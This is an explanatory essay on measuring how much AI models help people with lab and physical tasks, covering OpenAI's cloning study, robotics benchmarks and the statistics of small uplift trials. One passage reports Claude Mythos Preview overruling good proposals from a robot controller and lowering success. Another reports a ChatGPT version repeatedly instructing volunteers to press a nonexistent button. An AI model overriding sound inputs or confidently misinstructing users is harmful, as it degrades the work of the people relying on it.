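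This is good evidence that the variant's advantage didn't depend on the scientists' manual skill, although it covers only one variant and two kinds of operator. It doesn't show that the robot followed the text literally, because a language model translated the instructions into the robot's movements and could have filled in missing details. The robot's ratio is also less reliable because its colony counts were low. With the counts in the table, random variation alone would give it a typical error of nearly 40%, compared with about 12% for the scientists' ratio.

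For some purposes, the absolute yield matters more than the ratio between methods. A laboratory that needs thousands of clones can't use a method that produces a tenth of them, however much it improves on the baseline. If someone gets no colonies from either method, the ratio is undefined. The 79-fold improvement therefore can't be used to estimate how much GPT-5 would help a novice, who may mishandle the materials before the choice of method makes any difference.

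### Whether the ideas came from the model

OpenAI argues that because it standardised the prompts and excluded human input, it can attribute the new ideas directly to the AI. The design rules out the most obvious alternative, that scientists at the bench thought of the improvements and passed them on. However, the company describes the process as free of human intervention but makes an exception for clarifying questions, and it doesn't say what anyone asked. A careless question could have ruled out a bad variant, but it is much less likely to have suggested an unfamiliar combination of two proteins.

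People contributed in other ways, though. They chose the task, partly because the standard method's simplicity left room for improvement. They decided what to measure, wrote the prompts, prohibited one class of ingredients, and postponed variants that needed materials the laboratory didn't have. They built the process that kept only the best results. They also did the manual work expertly, which made the results more likely to reflect each proposal's merit.

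Keeping the best of many attempts can make any source of proposals look good. With 57 variants, someone who picked changes at random from a list of plausible ones might also have found an improvement. Nobody tested that, or gave a human scientist the same 57 attempts, materials and results to learn from, so we don't know whether a cloning specialist would have done worse than GPT-5 or reached a 79-fold improvement in the first week.

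*Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025), a review, considers studies most informative when every method gets the same experimental budget, and cites earlier work that compared an algorithm with human decisions about chemical reactions. *Pre-trained knowledge elevates large language models beyond traditional chemical reaction optimizers* (MacKnight, Regio and colleagues, 2025) compared methods without new laboratory work. It used six published datasets in which chemists had already measured the possible combinations of conditions, so "running" an experiment meant looking up its result. All the methods therefore relied on the same chemists' measurements.

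The best language models matched or beat Bayesian optimisation, a standard statistical search method, on the five datasets that had a single goal. The researchers also included a random baseline, but no human one. They note that direct comparisons with experts remain scarce, and they built a website where chemists can attempt the same problems. A lookup table contains only what someone has already tried, so it could not have scored GPT-5's combination of proteins, which nobody had measured before.

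Whether an idea came from the model is also separate from how original it was. Researchers already knew what the two proteins did, and OpenAI lists earlier work that used one or both of them for related purposes. Miles Wang, who worked on the study at OpenAI, told Axios that the idea was a novel improvement but not a foundational breakthrough (*GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work*, 2025). Most human inventions also combine known parts, so this is no reason to deny the model credit for the combination.

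GPT-5 seems to have proposed changes that greatly improved this method when experts carried it out, and the experts probably didn't give it the ideas. The study doesn't show that GPT-5 is a better source of ideas than a scientist, and OpenAI says the improvements are specific to its set-up. The study also doesn't conflict with the Active Site trial, in which novices with AI did no better at cloning than novices without it. OpenAI's scientists started with a working method and knew how to carry it out, while Active Site's novices had to find one.

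Even when robots do the handwork, it can be hard to separate the model's contribution from people's. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. Over six rounds, GPT-5 designed 29,527 mixtures for producing a test protein, and the cost fell to $422 per gram, 40% below the previous record of $698. But a large improvement came in the fourth round, when people gave the model internet access, data-analysis tools and a paper by the laboratory that held the record. They had also just improved two of the biological materials. Because these changes coincided, nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the model.

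The comparison with the record also doesn't account for differences in equipment and technique, because the $698 figure comes from the other laboratory's published results rather than from a control that Ginkgo ran itself.

The order of events is the best evidence of the model's contribution. Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, reports that GPT-5 proposed replacing an expensive ingredient with a cheaper one before it had access to the other laboratory's paper, which centered on the same substitution. GPT-5 therefore can't have copied the idea from that paper, although it may have learned something similar in training. A dated record of each proposal takes little effort to keep and can support a claim about where an idea came from even when the final result can't.

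### A simulated body that doesn't fall over

*HumanCLAW* (Siyao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) replaced the person with a simulated human body. Every half-second, a model received the view from the body's eyes and chose one of eight skills, such as walking, turning or sitting, along with a distance, angle or height. A separate program turned the choice into movement. The body could bump into walls and knock things over, but the simulation kept it from losing its balance, so falls couldn't cause failures.

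The researchers also tested how accurately the body followed commands. It walked 97% of the commanded distance and turned 99% of the commanded angle, but on stairs it reached only 74% to 79% of the commanded step height. Evaluators who use human staff could run a similar test by first giving them directions that are known to work. If technicians build 95 working radios from 100 good sets of directions, the evaluators know how many failures to expect from the handwork alone.

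Nine models attempted 1,218 tasks in 41 simulated houses. In each task, the model had to find an object, walk to within 20 centimetres of it and stop. In 597 of the tasks, it also had to sit on the object. The table shows three of the models.

| Model | Found the object | Reached it and stopped | Sat on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 | 64.9% | 42.4% | 16.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 58.1% | 28.7% | 11.1% |
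| GPT-5.5 | 55.1% | 13.9% | 3.4% |

No model did better than Gemini 3.1 at any stage. GPT-5.5 came within 20 centimetres of the object in 27.7% of tasks, twice as often as the table suggests, but in half of those tasks it didn't stop there. Across all nine models, 71% of attempts that reached a seat failed at sitting, and in most of those failures the body sat down where there was nothing to sit on. Siyao and colleagues conclude that the models recognise objects well but don't keep track of the body they control.

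That conclusion depends on where the researchers divided the work. If they had made "sit on the sofa" a single skill, the movement program would have handled the approach, and many of the errors would no longer have counted as the model's. The simulated body also had no sense of touch, so the models had to work out from pictures that there was no chair, which a person would feel at once. Siyao and colleagues acknowledge both problems and accept that the models may have lacked sensory information rather than ability.

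The software around the model also mattered a great deal. Before certain movements, it ran a short check, such as whether the path was clear, and could replace the chosen skill with a better one. In a test with Gemma on 100 tasks, removing this check cut the rate of reaching the object from 27% to 2%. The check repairs the model's choices much as a handy person's common sense would, but the researchers designed it and can switch it off to measure its effect, which evaluators can't do with common sense.

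### Changing how much the model has to control

Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) varied the division of work in *Claude plays robotics*. At the lowest level, a model set the forces in a robot's joints or directed each small movement of an arm. At higher levels, it wrote a program to control the robot, trained a controller, or gave orders to a controller that someone else had trained. The researchers tested 12 models, mostly in simulation, and gave every model the same prompt template at each level.

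Each model directed a robot arm 200 times across 40 kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove. When the models chose every movement themselves, they succeeded between 0% and 5.5% of the time. They did far better when MolmoAct, a program trained to control robot arms, proposed each movement and the language model could accept, change or replace it.

Most of that improvement came from MolmoAct. It did better alone than with any of the language models supervising it, so supervision hurt performance on these tasks. Claude Mythos Preview was the best model at directing the arm by itself, but it was a worse supervisor than two older Claude models because it overruled too many good proposals. Without the test of MolmoAct alone, a reader could easily have credited MolmoAct's skill to the language models.

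The researchers then set three new tasks. MolmoAct never completed any of them by itself, but Mythos Preview solved a significant portion of them when supervising MolmoAct. Those successes are hard to explain without the language model, although each model had only 36 attempts. A human trial could do the same by choosing tasks that staff almost always fail without instructions.

Small amounts of information also improved the results. On ten of the kitchen tasks, Mythos Preview's success rate rose from 6% to 32% when it could move a marker over the camera image and get back what was at that point and how far away it was. On walking tasks, every model improved when it was given the direction the robot was facing. People already have this sort of information. Someone using a soldering iron knows where their hand is, so a model can guide them without that information.

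Speed is another difference. Models respond too slowly to keep a legged robot upright, so Berman and colleagues paused the simulation while each model decided what to do. That pause would be unrealistic for a walking robot, but a person at a workbench can put the iron down and wait for an answer.

People were still needed in the tests with a real robot dog, the type used in Project Fetch. One model detected its target's reflection in a glass door and sent the robot towards the glass, so the researchers had to stop the robot. Physical trials were also too slow to repeat many times, so most of the evidence comes from simulation.

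Newer models will probably score higher, especially if developers train them for a particular set of controls. *HITCH* (2026) does this for a humanoid robot, using recorded examples of successful control. Such a model's score reflects that training as well as its general ability, and may not carry over to other equipment.

Both robotics studies leave out most of what happens when a model instructs a person. The models issued commands in a fixed format, so they never had to explain a circuit diagram, notice that someone had misunderstood, or persuade a tired beginner to check a joint again. A model could be good at these tasks and bad at steering a robot arm, or the reverse. A command such as "turn 30 degrees" is clear to a machine but not much help to a person holding a circuit board.

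## What small trials can and cannot show

Trials in which people do the physical work are usually small. In the radio trial, each participant can be a first-time builder only once, and every attempt uses up a kit and four hours of supervision. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners ranged from fewer than 20 participants to almost 5,000, with a median of 110. Suppose the radio trial had 110 people, 55 in each arm, and the AI really raised the success rate from 30% to 45%. The trial would have a 37% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

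That 37% is the trial's statistical power, the probability that it detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. A trial with low power will usually miss a real effect, and when it detects one, it will usually overestimate its size.

### How many people a trial needs

Researchers commonly aim for 80% power with a two-sided significance level of 5%. Let *p* be the success rate without the AI, *q* the rate with it, and *m* the average of the two. The number of people needed in each arm is approximately

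*n* = [1.96 × √(2 × *m* × (1 − *m*)) + 0.84 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) + *q* × (1 − *q*))]² ÷ (*q* − *p*)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For 30% against 45%, the part in square brackets is 1.34 + 0.57 = 1.91, and its square is 3.65. Dividing by 0.15² gives just over 162, so the trial needs 163 people in each arm.

| Success rates compared in the radio trial | People needed per arm |
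|---|---|
| 10% with no help, 45% with the internet and AI | 25 |
| 30% with the internet, 45% with the internet and AI | 163 |
| 40% with AI search summaries, 45% with a dedicated AI model as well | 1,534 |

The formula divides by the square of the difference, so halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of people needed. A trial against the unassisted baseline therefore needs few people, but one against ordinary search may need too many to be practical. Fisher's exact test, which suits small numbers better, needs somewhat more people, about 30 per arm for the first comparison and 176 for the second.

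With 100 people in each arm, the radio trial has 59% power, so it would fail to detect the AI's 15-point effect about four times in ten.

### Floor and ceiling effects

When a task is so hard that almost everyone fails (a floor effect) or so easy that almost everyone succeeds (a ceiling effect), the trial's arms look alike whether or not the AI helps. Trost and colleagues' ultrasound trial had a ceiling effect on its main questions, because every scan by a nurse or an expert was adequate.

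When success rates are close to zero, even a large relative improvement is hard to detect. A trial needs 42 people per arm to detect an AI that doubles a success rate from 30% to 60%, but 435 per arm if the AI doubles it from 5% to 10%. It also needs 435 per arm if an AI halves the repair technicians' failures by raising their success rate from 90% to 95%.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* recommends tasks that few or no people in the control group can complete. If such a task is hard to find, the paper proposes making an ordinary one harder by limiting the time or mislabelling some of the supplies. This avoids a ceiling effect but may create a floor effect, because people with the AI may fail too. The paper also suggests dividing the work into segments and letting everyone attempt each segment, even after failing the one before. With the radio kit, someone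 who had put the components in the wrong places could receive a correctly laid-out board and go on to the soldering.

### Why significant results from weak trials exaggerate

Suppose the radio trial has only 20 people in each arm. The difference between the arms then has to be about 30 points, twice the AI's true effect, to reach significance. Any significant result that favours the AI will therefore greatly overstate its effect.

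| People per arm | Power | Smallest significant difference | Average difference when significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16% | About 30 points | 38 points |
| 100 | 59% | 13 points | 19 points |
| 163 | 80% | 11 points | 17 points |

Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call the average factor by which statistically significant results overstate the true effect the exaggeration ratio. The ratio is only 1.12 at 80% power, but it becomes a problem below about 50%. Below about 10%, a significant result also has a substantial chance of being in the wrong direction.

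One of their examples is a survey of 2,972 people in which the most attractive parents had daughters 56% of the time and other parents 48% of the time (p = 0.015). Earlier research on sex ratios suggested that any real difference would be well under one percentage point. Even if it were a full point, a survey of that size would be too small to measure it reliably. A significant result would have the wrong sign about one time in five and would overstate the difference eightfold on average.

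Low power is common in medicine too. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) estimates the median power of randomised trials at 13% and calculates that a significant result from a trial with that power overstates the effect by a factor of about 2.9.

An exaggerated result can also ruin the next trial. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) describes researchers who plan a follow-up around an inflated estimate, recruit too few patients, and then conclude that the first result failed to replicate. With the radio kit, someone who believed the 38-point figure would calculate that 26 people per arm were enough for 80% power, but the true power would be about 20%.

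For this reason, Gelman and Carlin advise researchers to take the assumed effect from outside evidence rather than from their own pilot. There is little such evidence for AI uplift. Few trials exist, the models keep changing, and forecasts can be badly wrong, as they were for Active Site.

### Ten novices at Los Alamos

A trial with ten participants can settle little, as the pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory shows. Researchers recruited employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory and randomly assigned five to use the internet alone and five to use the internet and OpenAI's o1 model. Each participant had three days to get harmless bacteria to produce a particular protein. Participants worked separately while staff watched, and anyone who failed could try again.

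On the first attempt, three of the five people with the AI completed all three days, compared with one of the five without it. Most of the failures came on the second day, when two of the five people with the AI and three of the four remaining people without it dropped out.

The difference of 40 percentage points is large, but chance could easily produce it. The one-sided p-value from Fisher's exact test is 0.26, and an approximate 95% confidence interval runs from −16 to 73 points.

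| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0.26 |
| Completed within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.50 |
| Laboratory test confirmed the protein | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0.50 |

The figures for two attempts come from the study's table of individual participants. The text mentions only one additional success in the internet group on the second attempt, but the table lists two, and the text's total of three out of five agrees with the table.

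One person in each group completed all three days of work, but the final test found none of the protein. An evaluator who wants to know whether people can make the product should use the confirmed results, where the AI group is ahead by one person.

Expert help makes the results harder to interpret. An expert helped participants who were stuck, for example with writing another prompt, and those who reached an impasse got brief guidance before their second attempt. Four people in the internet group needed a second attempt, compared with two in the AI group, so the help may have narrowed the gap between the groups. The second attempts also started at different points. According to the table, two people in the internet group resumed from the second day, while both people in the AI group started again from the first.

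Most people without the AI could complete the task, so the researchers concluded that it was too easy to reveal much uplift. They cautioned that their own help may be part of why so many succeeded. The pilot therefore can't show how often novices in either group would succeed without that help.

A trial this small could hardly have reached significance. With two of five people succeeding in the internet group, even five out of five in the AI group would give a one-sided p-value of 0.083. A p-value below 0.05 would require either five successes with the AI and at most one without it, or four with it and none without it. If the true success rates were the radio trial's 30% and 45%, a trial this size would produce such a result about 3% of the time.

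### Why 153 people were too few

Active Site's trial was about 15 times as large and still had too little power for its main outcome. Hong and colleagues had calculated that 75 people per arm would give 90% power to detect the expected difference between 18.8% and 40.4%, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. The actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%, too close to zero for the trial to reliably detect a difference.

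At the 6.6% success rate observed in the internet arm, the researchers calculate that they had 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 (an increase to about 12%) and 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3. They had originally planned for a difference that was also close to an odds ratio of 3, but the same relative benefit became harder to detect because fewer people succeeded. Detecting an odds ratio of 2 with 80% power and a two-sided test would have taken roughly 400 people per arm.

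Statisticians often warn against calculating power after a trial because, as Gelman and Carlin explain, researchers tend to plug in the effect they have just observed or use low power to excuse a disappointing result. Hong and colleagues avoided the first problem by using hypothetical effects. The confidence interval leads to the same conclusion without a power calculation. It runs from 9.9 points in favour of the internet arm to 6.9 points in favour of the AI arm, and a gain of 6.9 points would have doubled the success rate.

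### Partial progress and pooled results

To get more information from so few successes, Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The AI arm was ahead at 21 of them. The steps are far from independent, because the same people attempted all the tasks, and nobody can reach the fifth step of a task without passing the first four, so a lead at the beginning tends to carry through to the end. A result at least this lopsided is therefore more likely to happen by chance than if each step were an independent coin toss, in which case it would happen about once in 180,000 trials.

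The statistical model for this analysis uses only the furthest step each person reached in each task. It estimates an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that the AI made people more likely to get further. This suggests the AI helped people make progress, but it isn't strong evidence for any single task.

The trial's milestones, partial goals that the researchers had registered in advance, show a less consistent pattern.

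| Milestone reached | Internet arm | AI arm | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 64.5% | 75.3% | 0.099 |
| Molecular cloning | 23.7% | 28.6% | 0.307 |
| Virus production | 13.2% | 13.0% | 0.607 |
| Measuring RNA | 9.2% | 18.2% | 0.084 |

Counting steps also requires someone to decide what counts as passing each one. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the original analysis had been too generous at one step. It counted 56 people in the AI arm as having requested the correct materials for cloning, but many of them had requested several items, only some of which were right. According to participants' notebooks, only 29 people went on to use a combination and method that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. The success rate for the hands-on part was therefore as high as 41%, rather than 21%, and more of the failures than first appeared came from choosing the wrong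 materials or method. If the original count was equally generous to the internet arm, the comparison between the arms may still hold, but the explanation for the failures changes.

Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which starts with mild assumptions about plausible effects and updates them using the data. The model includes the individual abilities described earlier and treats the tasks as related, so the estimate for a task with few successes also uses data from the others. It estimates that the AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that interval and about an 86% probability that the AI helps at all.

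The pooled result is more informative than the main result, whose interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, because it makes a large harmful effect much less plausible. (The two intervals have the same upper limit by coincidence.) But the "typical task" is an average over five tasks, one of which was pipetting coloured liquid. A single ratio also can't apply equally to all five, since more than half of the internet arm succeeded at cell culture and no AI could have multiplied that rate by 2.62.

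The pooled analysis was also post hoc: the researchers designed it after seeing the results. As with adjustments for skill, choosing an analysis at that stage makes it easier to find an effect that isn't there. Someone who tests five unrelated outcomes at the 5% level has a 23% chance of at least one false positive. Hong and colleagues reduced this risk by labelling the analysis as post hoc, fitting four versions of the statistical model, which gave similar results, and publishing their code. Still, the 1.42 is better treated as a prediction for the next trial to test than as a finding equal to the registered outcome.

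Changes made without knowledge of the results are much less concerning. The researchers lowered the threshold for success at virus production after the trial ended but before they knew which participants were in which arm, so they could not have chosen the new threshold to favour the AI.

### People, teams and repeated attempts

A trial can look larger than it is if researchers count attempts instead of people. Ten people made the sixteen attempts at Los Alamos. Someone who fails once because of shaky hands is likely to fail again for the same reason, so a second attempt provides less new information than a first attempt by someone else would.

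Statisticians measure this similarity with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between people or groups. If each person makes *k* attempts and the correlation is *r*, researchers divide the total number of attempts by 1 + (*k* − 1) × *r* to get the equivalent number of independent attempts.

In Trost and colleagues' trial, eight nurses made 30 scans each, 240 in total. Suppose the correlation between scans by the same nurse was 0.05, which is quite low. The 240 scans would then provide as much information as about 98 independent ones (240 divided by 1 + 29 × 0.05, or 2.45). At a correlation of 0.2, they would provide only as much as about 35.

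| Operators | Scans each | Total scans | Equivalent independent scans at a correlation of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 30 | 240 | 98 |
| 8 | 100 | 800 | 134 |
| 16 | 15 | 240 | 141 |

Sixteen nurses with 15 scans each would provide more information than eight nurses with 100 each. Even with unlimited scans, eight nurses could never provide more information than 160 independent scans at this correlation. The calculation applies when each operator works in only one condition, not to a crossover trial, where an operator's general ability largely cancels out.

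Team members are even more closely linked, because they share one result. If the radio trial's 100 people per arm worked in teams of four, each arm would produce 25 results instead of 100. With success rates of 30% and 45%, the trial's power would fall from 59% to 19%. Project Fetch had one team in each condition, so it provided only one comparison.

Participants can also end up grouped by accident. If one technician supervises everyone with the AI and another supervises everyone without it, a difference between the technicians will look like an effect of the AI, however many people take part. To avoid this, evaluators can rotate the technicians between the two conditions or assign several separate sessions to each condition.

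### Description or strict thresholds

After running their pilot, the Los Alamos researchers concluded that formal hypothesis tests make no sense for uplift studies. They argue that people vary too much in aptitude and motivation, that the outcome is too hard to measure, and that nobody currently needs a single yes-or-no answer. They prefer a detailed record of what people do at each stage.

The best example of what a small trial can show comes from an earlier version of the study, in which volunteers used a version of ChatGPT with video and voice. It repeatedly told them to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. The researchers could learn this without a control group or a p-value, and it gave them the idea of having models refuse, as a safeguard, to give detailed instructions for operating laboratory equipment. Volunteers also found the video and voice features distracting,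 and those who used o1 said its long answers slowed them down.

Small studies are good at finding common problems. A problem that affects a third of users has an 87% chance of affecting at least one person in a group of five, but one that affects one user in 20 has only a 23% chance.

One proposed rule of thumb sets the size of the AI group at one divided by the probability that a malicious person would give up after a failed attempt. If that probability is 1%, the group should have about 100 people, so that the study can detect success that happens about 1% of the time. But a group of 100 would have only a 63% chance of including at least one success, and it would take about 300 people to raise that chance to 95%.

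*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* takes nearly the opposite position, recommending that trials recruit enough participants to meet its threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims. It recommends this because early studies set precedents for a young field, researchers have many opportunities to choose a favourable analysis, and the results may affect decisions about releasing models.

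Under the stricter threshold, the radio trial would need 276 people per arm instead of 163. With 163 per arm, it would have only 50% power. With five people per arm, no result could meet the threshold in a two-sided test, because the p-value would be 0.008 even if everyone with the AI succeeded and everyone without it failed.

The guidelines are more flexible than the number suggests. They recommend describing evidence as suggestive, strong or very strong instead of significant or not, and always reporting an effect size and a confidence interval. They allow weaker thresholds for direct replications and for registered trials with more than 1,000 people per group. They also recommend using interviews, chat logs and screen recordings to learn why an effect occurred, which is much of what the Los Alamos researchers want. The guidelines state that nobody has yet tested whether following them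 improves research.

The Los Alamos argument seems right about pilots but wrong about uplift studies in general. Variation between people is a reason to recruit more of them, and statistical tests are designed to distinguish a real effect from ordinary variation. Developers also make yes-or-no decisions about whether to release a model. A detailed description of ten people can suggest why an AI might help, but a developer can't use it to estimate how many more people would succeed.

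A p-value also omits much of what a developer needs to know, because it only measures how well the data fit an effect of exactly zero. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* criticises Gelman and Carlin's measures as unhelpful for designing studies or interpreting results, and instead proposes testing whether an effect exceeds a minimum size. For the radio kit, evaluators might decide that an effect under 5 points is too small to matter. The trial with 100 people per arm would then be inconclusive, because its confidence interval extends down to about 2 points.

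### Reading the upper limit

When a trial tests whether an AI is dangerous, the most important figure is often the upper end of the confidence interval. A developer needs to know how large the uplift could plausibly be, and a result that isn't statistically significant may still be compatible with a very large uplift.

Suppose six of the 20 people in each arm of a small radio trial succeed. The estimated uplift is zero, but the confidence interval runs from about −28 to 28 points. The trial with 100 people per arm found an uplift of 15 points, with an interval from 2 to 28. Someone who looks only at significance will find the small trial reassuring and the large one worrying, although both intervals include uplifts of up to about 28 points.

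A trial in which everyone fails can mislead in the same way. If the true success rate with the AI is 45%, about 5% of five-person trials will have no successes. A report that none of five novices could do something dangerous with an AI's help is therefore weak evidence that novices can't do it.

Evaluators can plan for this by deciding beforehand how much uplift would be unacceptable. Suppose the limit for the radio kit is 20 points. If the AI adds nothing, a trial with about 83 people per arm has an 80% chance of putting the upper end of the interval below the limit. If the AI adds 15 points, the same 80% chance requires about 1,440 people per arm, because the true uplift is only 5 points below the limit.

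For the Active Site trial, the upper limit is more useful than the p-value of 0.759. Hong and colleagues say their pooled analysis probably rules out an increase of more than 2.62 times on a typical task. METR reports that the results led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat. That seems reasonable, since many specialists had expected a larger effect. But the main outcome's upper limit was also 2.62, and multiplying the internet arm's 6.6% by 2.62 gives about 17%, or one novice in six. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many people would try and how much damage one success could do.

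These limits account only for chance, not for newer models, people who have spent a year learning to use AI, or software that makes it easier to use. For this reason, Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. METR recommends that companies develop safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them, because building and testing them can take months.

Whether a trial is judged by significance or by the upper limit also affects who has a reason to pay for a large one. If a model counts as safe until someone finds a significant uplift, a developer that wants to release it benefits from a small trial, and a significance threshold of 0.005 increases that benefit. If the developer must instead show that the uplift is below a stated limit, a small trial will usually fail, so the developer has a reason to recruit more people.
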